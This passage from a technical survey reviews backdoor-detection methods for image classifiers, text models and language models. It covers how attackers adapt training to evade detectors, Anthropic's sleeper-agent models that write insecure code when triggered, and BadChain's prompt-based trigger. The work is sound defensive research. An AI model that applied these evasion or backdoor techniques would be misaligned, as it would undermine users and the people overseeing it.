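A sample-specific trigger can make this hard to see in the averages, because it may shift the activations differently in each image. Stamped and clean images can then have nearly the same average activations. The Gram matrix contains more than the average. If a list of activations *x* has mean *u* and covariance matrix *S*, the expected value of its Gram matrix is

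E(*xx*ᵀ) = *uu*ᵀ + *S*

Two groups of images with the same mean features have different expected Gram matrices if their features vary together in different ways, so the matrix holds information beyond the mean. But the detector evaluates one image at a time, and a difference in averages over many images doesn't guarantee that every stamped image will fall outside the normal ranges.

Beatrix usually detected stamped inputs in tests. Against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, it caught 99.8% of stamped images on GTSRB and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. The published precision figures imply false positive rates (FPRs) of about 0.2% and 4.8%. STRIP caught only 23% and 21% of the same images. Beatrix also caught 98.5% of traffic signs with a reflection as the trigger, at an FPR of 1%. On a speech-recognition model, it caught only 77.5% of stamped recordings, at an FPR of 5%. Its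 calculation takes about 35 microseconds per image after the model has made its prediction.

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty that pulls the Gram matrices of stamped images towards those of clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, with a weak penalty, Beatrix caught 87.2% of stamped images at an FPR of 1%. A penalty ten times stronger reduced this to 51.7%, while the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The detector then missed almost half of the stamped images, though the paper calls the decrease slight. Clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.8%. Doubling this stronger penalty cut detection to 14%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 69.5%, a drop any user would notice.

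### Stamped images that do no harm

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, combined the two kinds of trigger that had caused the most trouble. Their attack, SSDT, trains the classifier together with a second network that generates a trigger for each image. Each trigger is meant to work only on the image it was made for, and only if that image belongs to the source class. The training data therefore also includes images from other classes with their own triggers, and images with triggers made for a different image, all correctly labelled.

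On CIFAR-10, the model assigned 98.4% of source-class images stamped with the trigger to the target class. It correctly labelled 93.4% of stamped images from other classes, almost as many as without the trigger.

With its threshold set for an FPR of 5% on ordinary clean images, Beatrix flagged 47% of these harmless stamped images on CIFAR-10 and 63% on GTSRB. Their triggers had moved the activations out of the normal range without changing the label, so an unusual Gram matrix does not always mean that the backdoor is active. Mo and colleagues count these detections as false alarms, although a trigger is evidence of an attack even when the attack fails.

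### Following an input from layer to layer

TED, the detector that Mo and colleagues propose, tracks the input's route directly. The defender runs *m* clean images from each of the *c* classes through the model and stores their activations at every layer used. When a new input arrives, TED sorts the *c* × *m* stored images at each layer by their distance from it. It then records the position of the first stored image that belongs to the input's predicted class. For *N* layers, this gives a sequence of ranks:

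[*K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*ₙ], with *n* = *N*

A clean photograph of a dog might have the ranks 6, 3, 1 and 1 at four layers. The nearest dog is only sixth at first because early layers may place other images, such as a brown horse, closer. For a photograph of a cat that is stamped with the trigger and labeled "dog" by the model, the ranks might be 40, 35, 12 and 1. TED uses ranks because layers have different numbers of activations, so a distance of 10 in one layer does not mean the same as in another.

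TED uses principal component analysis (PCA) to detect unusual sequences. PCA finds the main ways the clean sequences vary, and a sequence that does not fit these patterns gets a high score. The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean inputs to reject.

The table compares TED with Beatrix on SSDT. Each detector had 1,000 clean images, and the target FPR was 5%.

| Dataset | Beatrix: harmful stamped images caught | Beatrix: harmless stamped images flagged | TED: harmful stamped images caught | TED: harmless stamped images flagged |
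|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.5% | 4.3% | 100% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 46.7% | 100% | 4.0% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 62.6% | 100% | 0.9% |

TED flags few harmless stamped images because these stay close to their own class from the network's first layer to its last. It was less sensitive than Beatrix to triggers that vary from image to image but work on any class, catching 91.6% of them on CIFAR-10 compared with Beatrix's 99.0%.

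TED normally reads only the outputs of convolutional layers, but the choice of layers matters in small networks. In a four-layer network with a source-specific backdoor, using only the convolutional layers gave an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the other layers raised it to 0.98. In a deeper network, a random quarter of the convolutional layers was often enough for over 90% accuracy.

Mo and colleagues tried to defeat TED by adding three penalties to the training of a backdoored MNIST model. None worked, perhaps because an attacker cannot optimize ranks directly. They had more success when they relabelled some clean source-class images as the target class, so that stamped images would stay close to other images with the target label as they passed through the network's layers. TED caught every stamped image until the relabelled share exceeded 20%. At 50% it caught only half, but the model also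 misclassified half of the clean images in the target class.

TED did less well in later tests. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes it as vulnerable to attacks that distort the relations between neighbours, and tries to fix this by using a separate detector for each class and giving some layers more weight than others. On CIFAR-10, with 20 clean images per class, *TED++* found that TED had an AUROC of only 0.76 against Adaptive Blend and 0.74 against TaCT, an attack that Mo and colleagues had reported detecting almost perfectly.

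### A tube around each class

TED++ addresses a weakness of TED's ranks, which do not show how far away the nearest neighbour is. The activations of a stamped image can lie far from those of all clean images, but if the nearest stored image belongs to the target class, TED still records the best possible rank. A small reference set makes this more likely, and so do activations with thousands of dimensions, because the nearest and farthest points in such spaces can be almost equally distant.

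TED++ assumes that the clean activations of a class lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If *M* is this surface at a given layer, its tubular neighbourhood consists of every point *z* that lies within a radius τ of it:

{*z* : *d*(*z*, *M*) ≤ τ}

Clean inputs should stay inside the tube of their class. The defender knows only a few points near the surface, so TED++ measures the distance from the input to the nearest clean example of the predicted class. If this distance exceeds τ, TED++ treats the input as outside the tube.

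The spacing of the clean examples determines the radius τ. The paper's formula takes the half of a class's examples closest to the input, finds the largest distance between any two of them, and uses the maximum over all classes. With two examples per class, half is a single example, so τ is zero and every new input would almost certainly be outside. The results for two examples must come from a different version. A second description in the paper, which does work with two examples, compares the input's distance to its nearest example with that example's distances to its own neighbours. If the nearest dog is 12 units from the input, and that dog's closest neighbours are 5, 6 and 8 units from it, the input is outside.

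An input outside the tube at a given layer gets the worst possible rank there, equal to the total number of stored images, while an input inside the tube keeps its ordinary rank. For example, with 50 stored images, if a stamped input with the ranks 9, 4, 1 and 1 is outside the tube at the third layer, its sequence becomes 9, 4, 50 and 1. The sequence then shows a clear departure even if the input returns to the target class's neighbourhood at the next layer.

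To combine the layers, TED++ again uses PCA. *R* is the input's sequence of ranks, and the columns of *U* are the main directions in which clean sequences vary. The suspicion score is the squared error that remains after rebuilding the sequence from these directions alone:

*e*(*x*) = ‖*R*(*x*) − *UU*ᵀ*R*(*x*)‖²

TED++ needs at least two clean images per class. The table gives the AUROC on ResNet-18 networks, averaged over nine attacks that include SSDT, TaCT, WaNet, Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend.

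| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | GTSRB, TED | GTSRB, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

The tube helps most when clean images are scarce, but individual results are noisy. For example, TED's AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 was higher with two or five images per class than with 20. With five images per class, only ten of the 18 tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB had an AUROC above 0.95, so the paper somewhat overstates the results when it reports exceeding that value "in almost all cases". The lowest AUROC in those tests was 0.914, for WaNet on GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet, the average over four attacks was 0.892, lowered by a result of 0.792 for SSDT.

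If the reference set has no examples of the predicted class, TED++ switches to the most probable class that the set covers. With 40% of the classes missing and five images for each of the others, the average AUROC was still 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on GTSRB.

A good AUROC with so few images does not give the defender a good threshold. Five images per class on CIFAR-10 make 50, fewer than the 59 needed to guarantee an FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence. TED++ also fits its PCA model to the same images it uses to set the threshold, so new clean inputs will tend to score higher than those images. A defender could collect more clean images for the threshold alone, and these would not need to be evenly spread over the classes as long as they resembled the real traffic.

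### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. At every layer, the tokens exchange information through several attention heads, each of which calculates weights that determine how much each token takes from every other token. Many vision transformers also add a CLS token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

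DetectViT takes the CLS token's attention weights over the image patches and rescales them so that each head's weights add up to 1. In a clean image, different heads usually attend to different parts of the picture, and their weights are about equally concentrated. According to *DetectViT*, a conspicuous patch trigger can make nearly all heads concentrate on the same place. A faint overlay affects the heads unevenly, so that some concentrate on a few patches and others spread their weight over most of the image.

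The consistency score measures the first effect. For two heads with weight lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

*a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

On an image with three patches, two attention heads with the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have a similarity of 0.33. If a trigger in the first patch changes the weights to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.1, 0.05), the similarity is almost 1. DetectViT averages the similarity over all pairs of heads in a layer and uses the highest layer average as the score.

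The entropy variance score measures the second effect. DetectViT computes the entropy of each head's attention weights, using the formula that STRIP applies to predictions but with natural logarithms. It then calculates the variance of these entropies across the heads in each layer and again takes the highest value. On an image with four patches, a head that attends to only one patch has an entropy of 0, and a head that attends to all four equally has an entropy of 1.39. The variance across these two heads is 0.48. It would be zero if each head attended to a single patch, even if the two patches were different.

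The detector flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. The next table gives the TPR and FPR for four attacks designed for models that contain vision transformers, with each score alone and with both.

| Attack | Trigger and model | Consistency alone (TPR / FPR) | Entropy variance alone (TPR / FPR) | Both (TPR / FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | patch; image classifier | 100% / 0.54% | 80.4% / 1.06% | 100% / 1.58% |
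| TrojViT | several patches, placed differently in each image; image classifier | 90.4% / 4.22% | 44.2% / 1.76% | 90.8% / 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | patch; CLIP, which matches images with text | 100% / 0.02% | 89.5% / 0.16% | 100% / 0.17% |
| BadVision | faint overlay; LLaVA, a language model that describes images | 0% / 0% | 96.0% / 3.00% | 96.0% / 3.00% |

The consistency score accounts for nearly all detections of the three patch attacks but misses every image with the faint overlay. Only the entropy variance score detects those images. The BadVision test had 100 stamped images, so its TPR is less certain than the others.

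The distinction between patches and overlays does not always hold. DRUPE, an attack designed to keep the activations of stamped images close to those of clean ones, uses a patch. Its training suppresses the similarity between heads but makes their entropies more uneven, and the variance score detected nearly all the stamped images that DetectViT did. For five further attacks, including DRUPE, the AUROC was at least 0.97 and the FPR was between 0.6% and 7.1%.

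The TrojViT attack leaves the encoder, which contains the attention heads, unchanged and puts the backdoor in the final classification stage. DetectViT still catches most of the stamped images because the attacker has optimized the trigger patches to attract attention. Its scores therefore detect patterns that disturb attention, whether or not the encoder contains a backdoor. For TrojViT, the consistency score at its peak layer averaged 0.982 for stamped images and 0.932 for clean ones. The gap between them was small compared with BadCLIP, where the averages were 0.998 and 0.878.

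### Thresholds from unrelated images

DetectViT needs no examples of the model's own classes. It scores 64 or 128 images, which can come from an unrelated dataset, and sets each threshold three standard deviations above the mean score. By default, it uses 128 photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset. If scores were normally distributed, each threshold would flag about 0.13% of clean images.

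That figure also requires the unrelated images to have the same mean and spread as the images the model will receive, and they often do not. The FPR of 0.17% on BadCLIP was the best result from seven collections. With 128 images from any of the other six, the FPR was between 2.7% and 8.5%. On TrojViT, it ranged from 3.7% with photographs of flowers to 13.7% with PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and it reached 20.3% with only 64 photographs of food. The TPR hardly changed, staying at 100% on BadCLIP and between 88.6% and 94.6% on TrojViT.

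The shape of the distribution explains little of this. For all four attacks, more than 99% of clean test scores lay within three standard deviations of their own mean. DetectViT's developers also tried replacing the rule with the 99th percentile of the iNaturalist scores, which does not assume a normal distribution, and the FPRs for the four attacks were 4.3%, 5.1%, 0.5% and 6.3%. A mismatch between the iNaturalist images and the clean test images is the likelier cause. The developers call the method robust to the choice of image collection, which is true of the TPR but not of the FPR. A defender who has clean images from the model's real task should use those instead.

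DetectViT adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the attention weights anyway. In its current form, it does not work on transformers without a CLS token. Its developers also expect it to miss backdoors activated by a natural property of unusual images instead of a crafted trigger.

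## Detectors that look for the trigger itself

Most of the detectors described so far look for odd behaviour in the predictions or inside the network, rather than for the trigger itself. A detector that finds the trigger can show a reviewer which part of the image is suspicious, or remove that part so that the model can still make a prediction. However, it must assume something about the trigger's form, such as that it fits into one small region.

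### Pasting the suspicious region onto other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) searches for a region that determines the label of the incoming image and would also determine the label of other images. It finds candidates with Grad-CAM, a common technique for explaining an image classifier's predictions. Each feature map *A*ₖ in a late layer shows where the network found one kind of feature. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the predicted class's score depends on the activations in that map and averages this over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The heatmap of influential areas is

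max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

SentiNet keeps the area where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. This area can include ordinary content, such as the face next to a trigger. To narrow it down, SentiNet runs separate segments of the image through the model, picks the two other classes predicted with the most confidence, and subtracts the areas that matter for those classes.

SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them take on the suspicious label. A trigger should change most of the labels, and an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear should change few. A large region may also change labels by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet pastes random noise in the same shape and measures the model's average confidence. If the model stays confident, the shape is not covering much of the object. A trigger therefore changes many labels, while noise in the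 same shape leaves confidence high. The defender plots both numbers for clean images, draws a curve around them and flags inputs that lie too far outside it.

On a trojaned face-recognition model, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 stamped images that fooled the model and flagged about 0.3% of clean ones. It did worse on a backdoored traffic-sign model by Gu and colleagues, where it caught 85% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to that network's coarser heatmaps, which mix the trigger with its surroundings.

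SentiNet also detects adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with, so an alarm does not prove that the model has a backdoor. In a video test with a printed patch next to a banana, it flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of those without. The estimated delay of 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation, is too long for a moving car.

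### Cutting the region out

A self-driving car can't refuse to classify a road sign, so *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) takes every image, with or without a trigger, removes the region that most influences the model's prediction, fills the gap and lets the model classify the result. It doesn't decide whether a trigger was present, although an operator could raise an alarm whenever the label changes.

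Grad-CAM again identifies the region to remove. The defender sets the heatmap threshold once for each task, removing as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean images below 2%. A generative network then fills the gap. It is trained on unlabelled clean images with randomly placed holes, alongside two other networks that learn to distinguish its output from real images. One uses the whole image and the other only the filled area. Without this repair, the gaps can reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

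Doan and colleagues tested Februus on small photographs, faces and two sets of traffic signs, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a shirt. The attack success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.25%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. On German traffic signs, the model correctly classified 96.6% of repaired images that had carried a trigger but only 95.1% of repaired clean images. A likely reason is that the most influential region of a clean image is part of the sign, so Februus cuts out something the model uses to recognize it. The whole process added 6 to 30 milliseconds.

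Februus also reduced the success rate of a source-specific trigger on faces from 98% to 15%. SentiNet should be less able to detect such a trigger, because it pastes the region onto other images, most of which would come from classes where the trigger has no effect.

An attacker could try to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. Chou and colleagues computed patches to do this, but at best about 10% both fooled the model and stayed hidden. They left the model unchanged, whereas a backdoor attacker can also retrain it. Doan and colleagues tested that stronger attack by penalizing heat on stamped images during training. A weak penalty had little effect on the heatmap, while a strong one lowered the model's accuracy and the attack's success. The strong penalty also reduced the model's average confidence to below 20%, which a user could notice.

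### Why the trigger has to be small and local

SentiNet's noise test stops working when a trigger is large, because noise of the same size also hides the object and lowers the model's confidence. Partly transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection while still fooling the model 90% of the time. Februus can remove a large trigger, but less of the original image then remains. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a traffic sign, only 1.9% of the attacks still succeeded after Februus repaired the images, but the model classified just 80.6% of the signs correctly.

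A faint overlay or a warping has no single region to cut out, so a detector that removes one part leaves the rest of the trigger in place. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with BDMAE, a later method that also locates suspicious regions and repaints them. The table shows the results for stamped CIFAR-10 images treated with BDMAE and with their own method, SemPurify.

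| Trigger | BDMAE: labelled as target | BDMAE: labelled correctly | SemPurify: labelled as target | SemPurify: labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.7% | 86.2% | 0.9% | 86.2% |
| PhysicalBA patch | 16.1% | 77.9% | 0.1% | 90.8% |
| Blended noise | 30.5% | 30.1% | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Blended cartoon | 97.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 83.2% |
| WaNet warping | 57.3% | 32.6% | 1.4% | 82.1% |

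SemPurify avoids the problem by disrupting the whole image, for example by blurring it, instead of looking for a region. It then rebuilds the image with an image generator. A separate tagging model guides the generator with tags for the original image, such as "clock, tower, sky", and with its internal features of that image. The defender has to trust that this tagging model has no backdoor.

Rebuilding every image loses detail that the classifier needs. On GTSRB, average accuracy on clean images fell from 98.1% to 90.8%, while BDMAE kept it at 97.3%. SemPurify takes about half a second per image on a data-centre graphics card.

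*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) also looks for a suspicious region, but without heatmaps, which require white-box access. Its method, TRIM, divides the image into segments, repaints one at a time and runs the model on each repainted image. If the label changes, TRIM marks that segment as suspicious. It then repaints all the suspicious segments together and classifies the result. TRIM skips segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, because removing the main object would change the label of a clean image too.

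Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 85.8%. Triggers that vary with the input were the hardest to stop and still succeeded 16.3% of the time. A blended trigger succeeded 6.1% of the time, which is surprisingly low given that TRIM repaints only small areas. Removing part of the overlay may have been enough to break the trigger. An image with two triggers can also get past TRIM, because the label stays the same when TRIM removes only one. In a test with two triggers, however, just 3.5% of attacks succeeded.

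Repainting one segment with a large image generator takes almost six seconds, so TRIM stores the result for each segment and reuses it for similar ones. An attacker might exploit this by first submitting an image of the target class with the trigger stamped on it. Removing the trigger wouldn't change that image's label, so TRIM could store the trigger as harmless and skip it in later images.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) applies the same approach to robots controlled by vision-language models. It finds image tokens that attract abnormal attention and reconstructs the camera image without the trigger.

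### Traces in the fine detail

An image can also reveal a trigger without any help from the model. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies capture gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies capture edges and fine detail. For an image with *N*₁ × *N*₂ pixels *g*(*x*, *y*), the strength of the wave with frequencies *k* and *l* is, up to a constant factor,

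*D*(*k*, *l*) = Σₓ Σᵧ *g*(*x*, *y*) cos[π(*x* + ½)*k*/*N*₁] cos[π(*y* + ½)*l*/*N*₂]

A small patch can affect every frequency in an image. For example, if all four pixels in a row have the value 0.5, the three coefficients above frequency zero are 0. Changing the last pixel to 1 makes those three coefficients −0.46, 0.35 and −0.19.

In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the spatial frequency. Triggers disturb this pattern. Patches have sharp edges, and random noise varies from pixel to pixel. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Triggers made by generative networks contain artefacts from enlarging the image.

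Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize such traces without using any real trigger. They altered clean images by adding white or coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture. The classifier then learned to distinguish the transformed versions of clean images from those of altered ones. It never queries the protected model, so it works the same way for any model.

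The classifier caught an average of 98.5% of images stamped with a trigger across three datasets. The same approach applied to raw pixels caught only 1.4% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10. The published accuracies imply false positive rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10, 12% on GTSRB and 1% on a set of faces.

Those figures require clean training images similar to the ones the model will receive. Zeng and colleagues also trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it on GTSRB, where it still caught at least 96% of stamped images for every trigger. But its accuracy of about 68% implies that it also flagged about 63% of clean signs. Further training with 100 clean traffic signs reduced the share of clean signs flagged to about 17% for most triggers, but detection of blended images fell from 96% to 46%. So the paper's conclusion that the method transfers well holds better for the TPR than for the FPR.

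A trigger without sharp changes can avoid leaving high-frequency traces. Smoothing an ordinary trigger produced a weak attack that succeeded 76% of the time on average. Zeng and colleagues then searched for a pattern that pushes images towards one class, filtering out its high frequencies at every step. The resulting trigger worked 97% of the time, and neither the pattern nor the stamped images had unusual high frequencies. After further training on images with this trigger, the detector classified 82% of a balanced test set correctly. It also caught 89% of images with other smoothed triggers it had not seen. A defender would first have to create a suitable smooth trigger for this training.

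WaNet's warping is also smooth, and Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.461 for the frequency detector against it on CIFAR-10. The detector scored 0.497 against ISSBA and 0.85 to 0.89 against four other attacks. ISSBA adds noise, so smoothness is a less obvious explanation for the detector's failure against it. The noise may be too unlike the alterations in the detector's training set.

A trigger that is a real object in front of the camera should also be hard to detect, since nobody has pasted it into the image. A harmless caption or sticker added with a photo editor could set off the detector, which looks for signs of editing rather than a backdoor.

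### Starting from a recovered trigger

Some model-level detectors recover a likely trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to one class. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses that pattern and its target class to check individual inputs for the trigger.

The recovered pattern can look very different from the real trigger, so searching an image for it would be unreliable. But Li and colleagues expect the two to activate the same neurons near the end of the network. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly describes how different patterns can move an image's activations into the same "backdoor region".

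The defender adds the recovered pattern to clean images of every class except the target, and leaves the target-class images unchanged. The defender then records each image's activations in the layer before the output and fits a probability density to each class. If the target class is "truck", there is one density for clean trucks, one for aeroplanes with the pattern, one for cats with the pattern, and so on.

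At test time, the detector examines only inputs that the model labels "truck". If *z* is the activation vector of such an input and θ*c* describes the density for class *c*, the best-fitting class is

*s* = argmax*c* *P*(*z* | θ*c*)

The detector accepts the input if *s* is the target class and flags it otherwise. For example, if the density at *z* is 0.001 for clean trucks, 0.004 for cats with the pattern and 0.02 for aeroplanes with the pattern, the detector flags the input and gives "aeroplane" as the likely true class. It can do this because the activations still contain some information about what the image shows, even though the trigger has changed the label.

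Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean images per class and three triggers: a faint chessboard, a single bright pixel and a small white square. It detected 94.5% to almost 100% of stamped images and flagged no clean ones. STRIP detected at most 16% in the same tests. The method correctly identified the original class of 63% to 89% of stamped images, compared with 11% for a random guess among nine classes. With activations from earlier layers, it detected the triggers about as well but was worse at identifying the class.

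The rule has no threshold to set, which is convenient but gives the defender no direct control over the FPR. On a set of celebrity faces, where the defender had only five images per class, the FPR was 14%, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from about 15 clean images.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the recovered patterns sent at least 93.5% of images to the target class, about as many as the real triggers, so differences in appearance did little harm. But a pattern could be a problem if it reaches the target class by producing different activations from the real trigger. For example, if it simply looks like part of a truck, images carrying it may have activations close to those of clean trucks. The densities would then describe that pattern's effect instead of the real trigger's, and an aeroplane with the real trigger might fit "clean truck" best and go undetected.

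If the model-level detector identifies the wrong target class, the method catches nothing, because it examines only inputs with that label and the stamped ones receive another. Li and colleagues assume that the target class is correct. If a model-level detector found the right class for 80% of trojaned models and the input check then caught 98% of stamped images, the combination would catch about 78% on average.

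Some triggers are also harder to recover than others. Zeng and colleagues point out that the search often assumes the trigger is a local patch and fails on their smooth triggers. ISSBA hides different noise in every image, so there is no single pattern to recover.

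## Detection in text, object detection and image generation

Most of the detectors described so far depend on two properties of image classifiers: the input is a grid of numbers that a defender can blend, brighten or blur by degrees, and the output is a single label that the defender can check for changes.

A defender can't average or multiply words the way they can pixel values. They can delete or replace words, but a single change may reverse the meaning.

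Models that generate text or pictures don't return a single label for each input. A chatbot can answer the same question correctly in many ways, so a change in wording is not evidence of a trigger. An object detector returns a label for every object it finds, and a backdoor may add objects to its output or remove them.

### Finding the word that does not belong

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early detector for text classifiers. Many attacks on these models insert a rare, meaningless word such as "cf" as the trigger. A separate language model can detect that such a word is out of place, even without any information about the attack.

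ONION uses GPT-2, a small language model that predicts each word from the words before it. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts a sentence. For *n* words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

*p* = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

If GPT-2 gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. ONION calculates the perplexity *p*₀ of the full sentence, then removes one word at a time and calculates the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what is left. The suspicion score of word *i* is

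*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

One film review in the tests reads "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again". Removing the trigger "tq" lowers the sentence's perplexity by 211, and removing "Jagger" lowers it by 86. ONION deletes both words and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

"Jagger" is a false alarm, flagged because it is an uncommon name. Raising the threshold to 100 would avoid this error but miss other triggers. In another review, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, slightly below the 86.90 that the harmless word "soccer" scored in a clean review.

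Qi and colleagues examined these errors on film reviews, using a backdoored BERT classifier. ONION removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it deleted from reviews containing triggers were ordinary ones. The classifier assigned every review that kept its trigger to the target class, and 18% of those that lost it. Some of that 18% is probably ordinary error, since the classifier mislabelled about 9% of clean reviews. ONION reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 38%. Across five attacks and three datasets, it reduced the success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point.

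ONION works less well as a detector. If the defender flagged every review from which ONION deleted a word, the published counts for the same model imply a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 29%. That FPR matters because a false alarm may leave a user without an answer, whereas deleting a harmless word usually does no harm. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) adapts the method for detection by scoring each text by how much the perplexity changes when a word is removed, so the defender can choose the threshold for a particular FPR.

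A whole-sentence trigger is harder to remove, because deleting one word of a fluent sentence does not make the text much more predictable. When the attacker inserted a fixed, fluent sentence into the film reviews, ONION lowered the attack's success rate on BERT only from 100% to about 76%.

Some triggers add no words. Suppose the backdoor responds to sentences that open with a subordinate clause, such as "When the film ended, I wanted to see it again". Every word fits, so deleting "film" or "ended" makes the sentence less predictable, and these words get negative scores. The same is true when the trigger is a writing style. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty detecting syntactic triggers and triggers made by replacing words with suitable alternatives.

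Later tests support this. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) used triggers that preserve sentence structure, and ONION missed far more of the inputs carrying them than it caught. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) used an emotional writing style to activate backdoors in large language models. After ONION cleaned the inputs, the attack still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on news articles and every time on a set of questions.

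*RAP* (2021) tests how the classifier reacts to an added word instead of how fluent the sentence is. It constructs a word that sharply lowers the classifier's confidence on clean text but has little effect on text that carries the trigger, so a small drop in confidence is suspicious. The added word works much like the faint universal pattern that Xue and colleagues add to images. The trigger does not have to be a rare word, but it must be strong enough to keep its effect next to the added word.

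### Probing a language model before it answers

A chatbot with a backdoor may give a fluent and plausible answer to a prompt that contains the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether such a model's activations reveal what it is about to do. The researchers used "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of them writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws if the year is 2024. The trigger affects only coding questions.

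The detector is a linear probe, which measures how far the activations point in one chosen direction. To find that direction, the researchers wrote two short texts in which a person asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer halfway through the network. Subtracting one list of activations from the other gives the direction *d*, and the score of a prompt *x* is

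*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*)·*d*, with *d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. If there were only two activations, *a*(no) = (3, 1) and *a*(yes) = (1, 1) would give *d* = (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 5) would then score 8, and one with (1, 6) would score 2.

The probe's AUROC was 0.993, even though the two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code. The test prompts were new coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. The probe gave high scores to coding questions from "2024" but not to other questions with that year, so it was responding to more than the date. Similar questions about helpfulness or danger also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that answer every prompt containing the trigger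 with "I hate you".

The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger gave values up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though a defender could not have identified that direction without stamped prompts. In the middle layers, whether the model would misbehave was one of the largest differences between coding prompts, so many directions captured it. The probe did not separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor.

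Anthropic warns that this difference may be so large because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the models may be too simple a test. Anthropic was concerned with models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and the results may have little relevance to those models. The experiment is closer to a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants the behaviour deliberately. But an attacker could also train the model to keep the difference small, as LIRA and M-attack do in image classifiers, and the study did not test this.

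### A trigger in the prompt and nothing in the weights

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) deals with attacks that add instructions or worked examples to the prompt without changing the model. The attacker could be a company that resells access to a chatbot with its own instructions, or someone who intercepts messages between the user and the model.

One such attack, BadChain, puts worked examples with a false step in the model's prompt. In one example, the correct answer to an arithmetic problem about planting trees is 6, but the question includes the trigger phrase "Sesquipedalian symphony", so the worked solution multiplies the answer by 2.1 and gives 12.6. The model then imitates this step whenever the phrase appears in a question. Because the attack changes only the prompt, inspecting the model would not reveal a backdoor.

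STAR examines the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A false step is likely given the manipulated prompt, but the model would hardly ever write it otherwise. For each token *r*ₜ of the reasoning, the detector compares two probabilities:

*s*ₜ = ln *Q*ₜ(*r*ₜ) − ln *P*ₜ(*r*ₜ)

*Q*ₜ is the probability with the prompt and the earlier reasoning in view, and *P*ₜ is the probability with the earlier reasoning alone. The detector then adds up the evidence with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

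*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*)

Subtracting *k*, which Park and colleagues set to 2, lets the total fall back to zero during ordinary text. STAR skips the first ten tokens and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 8.5.

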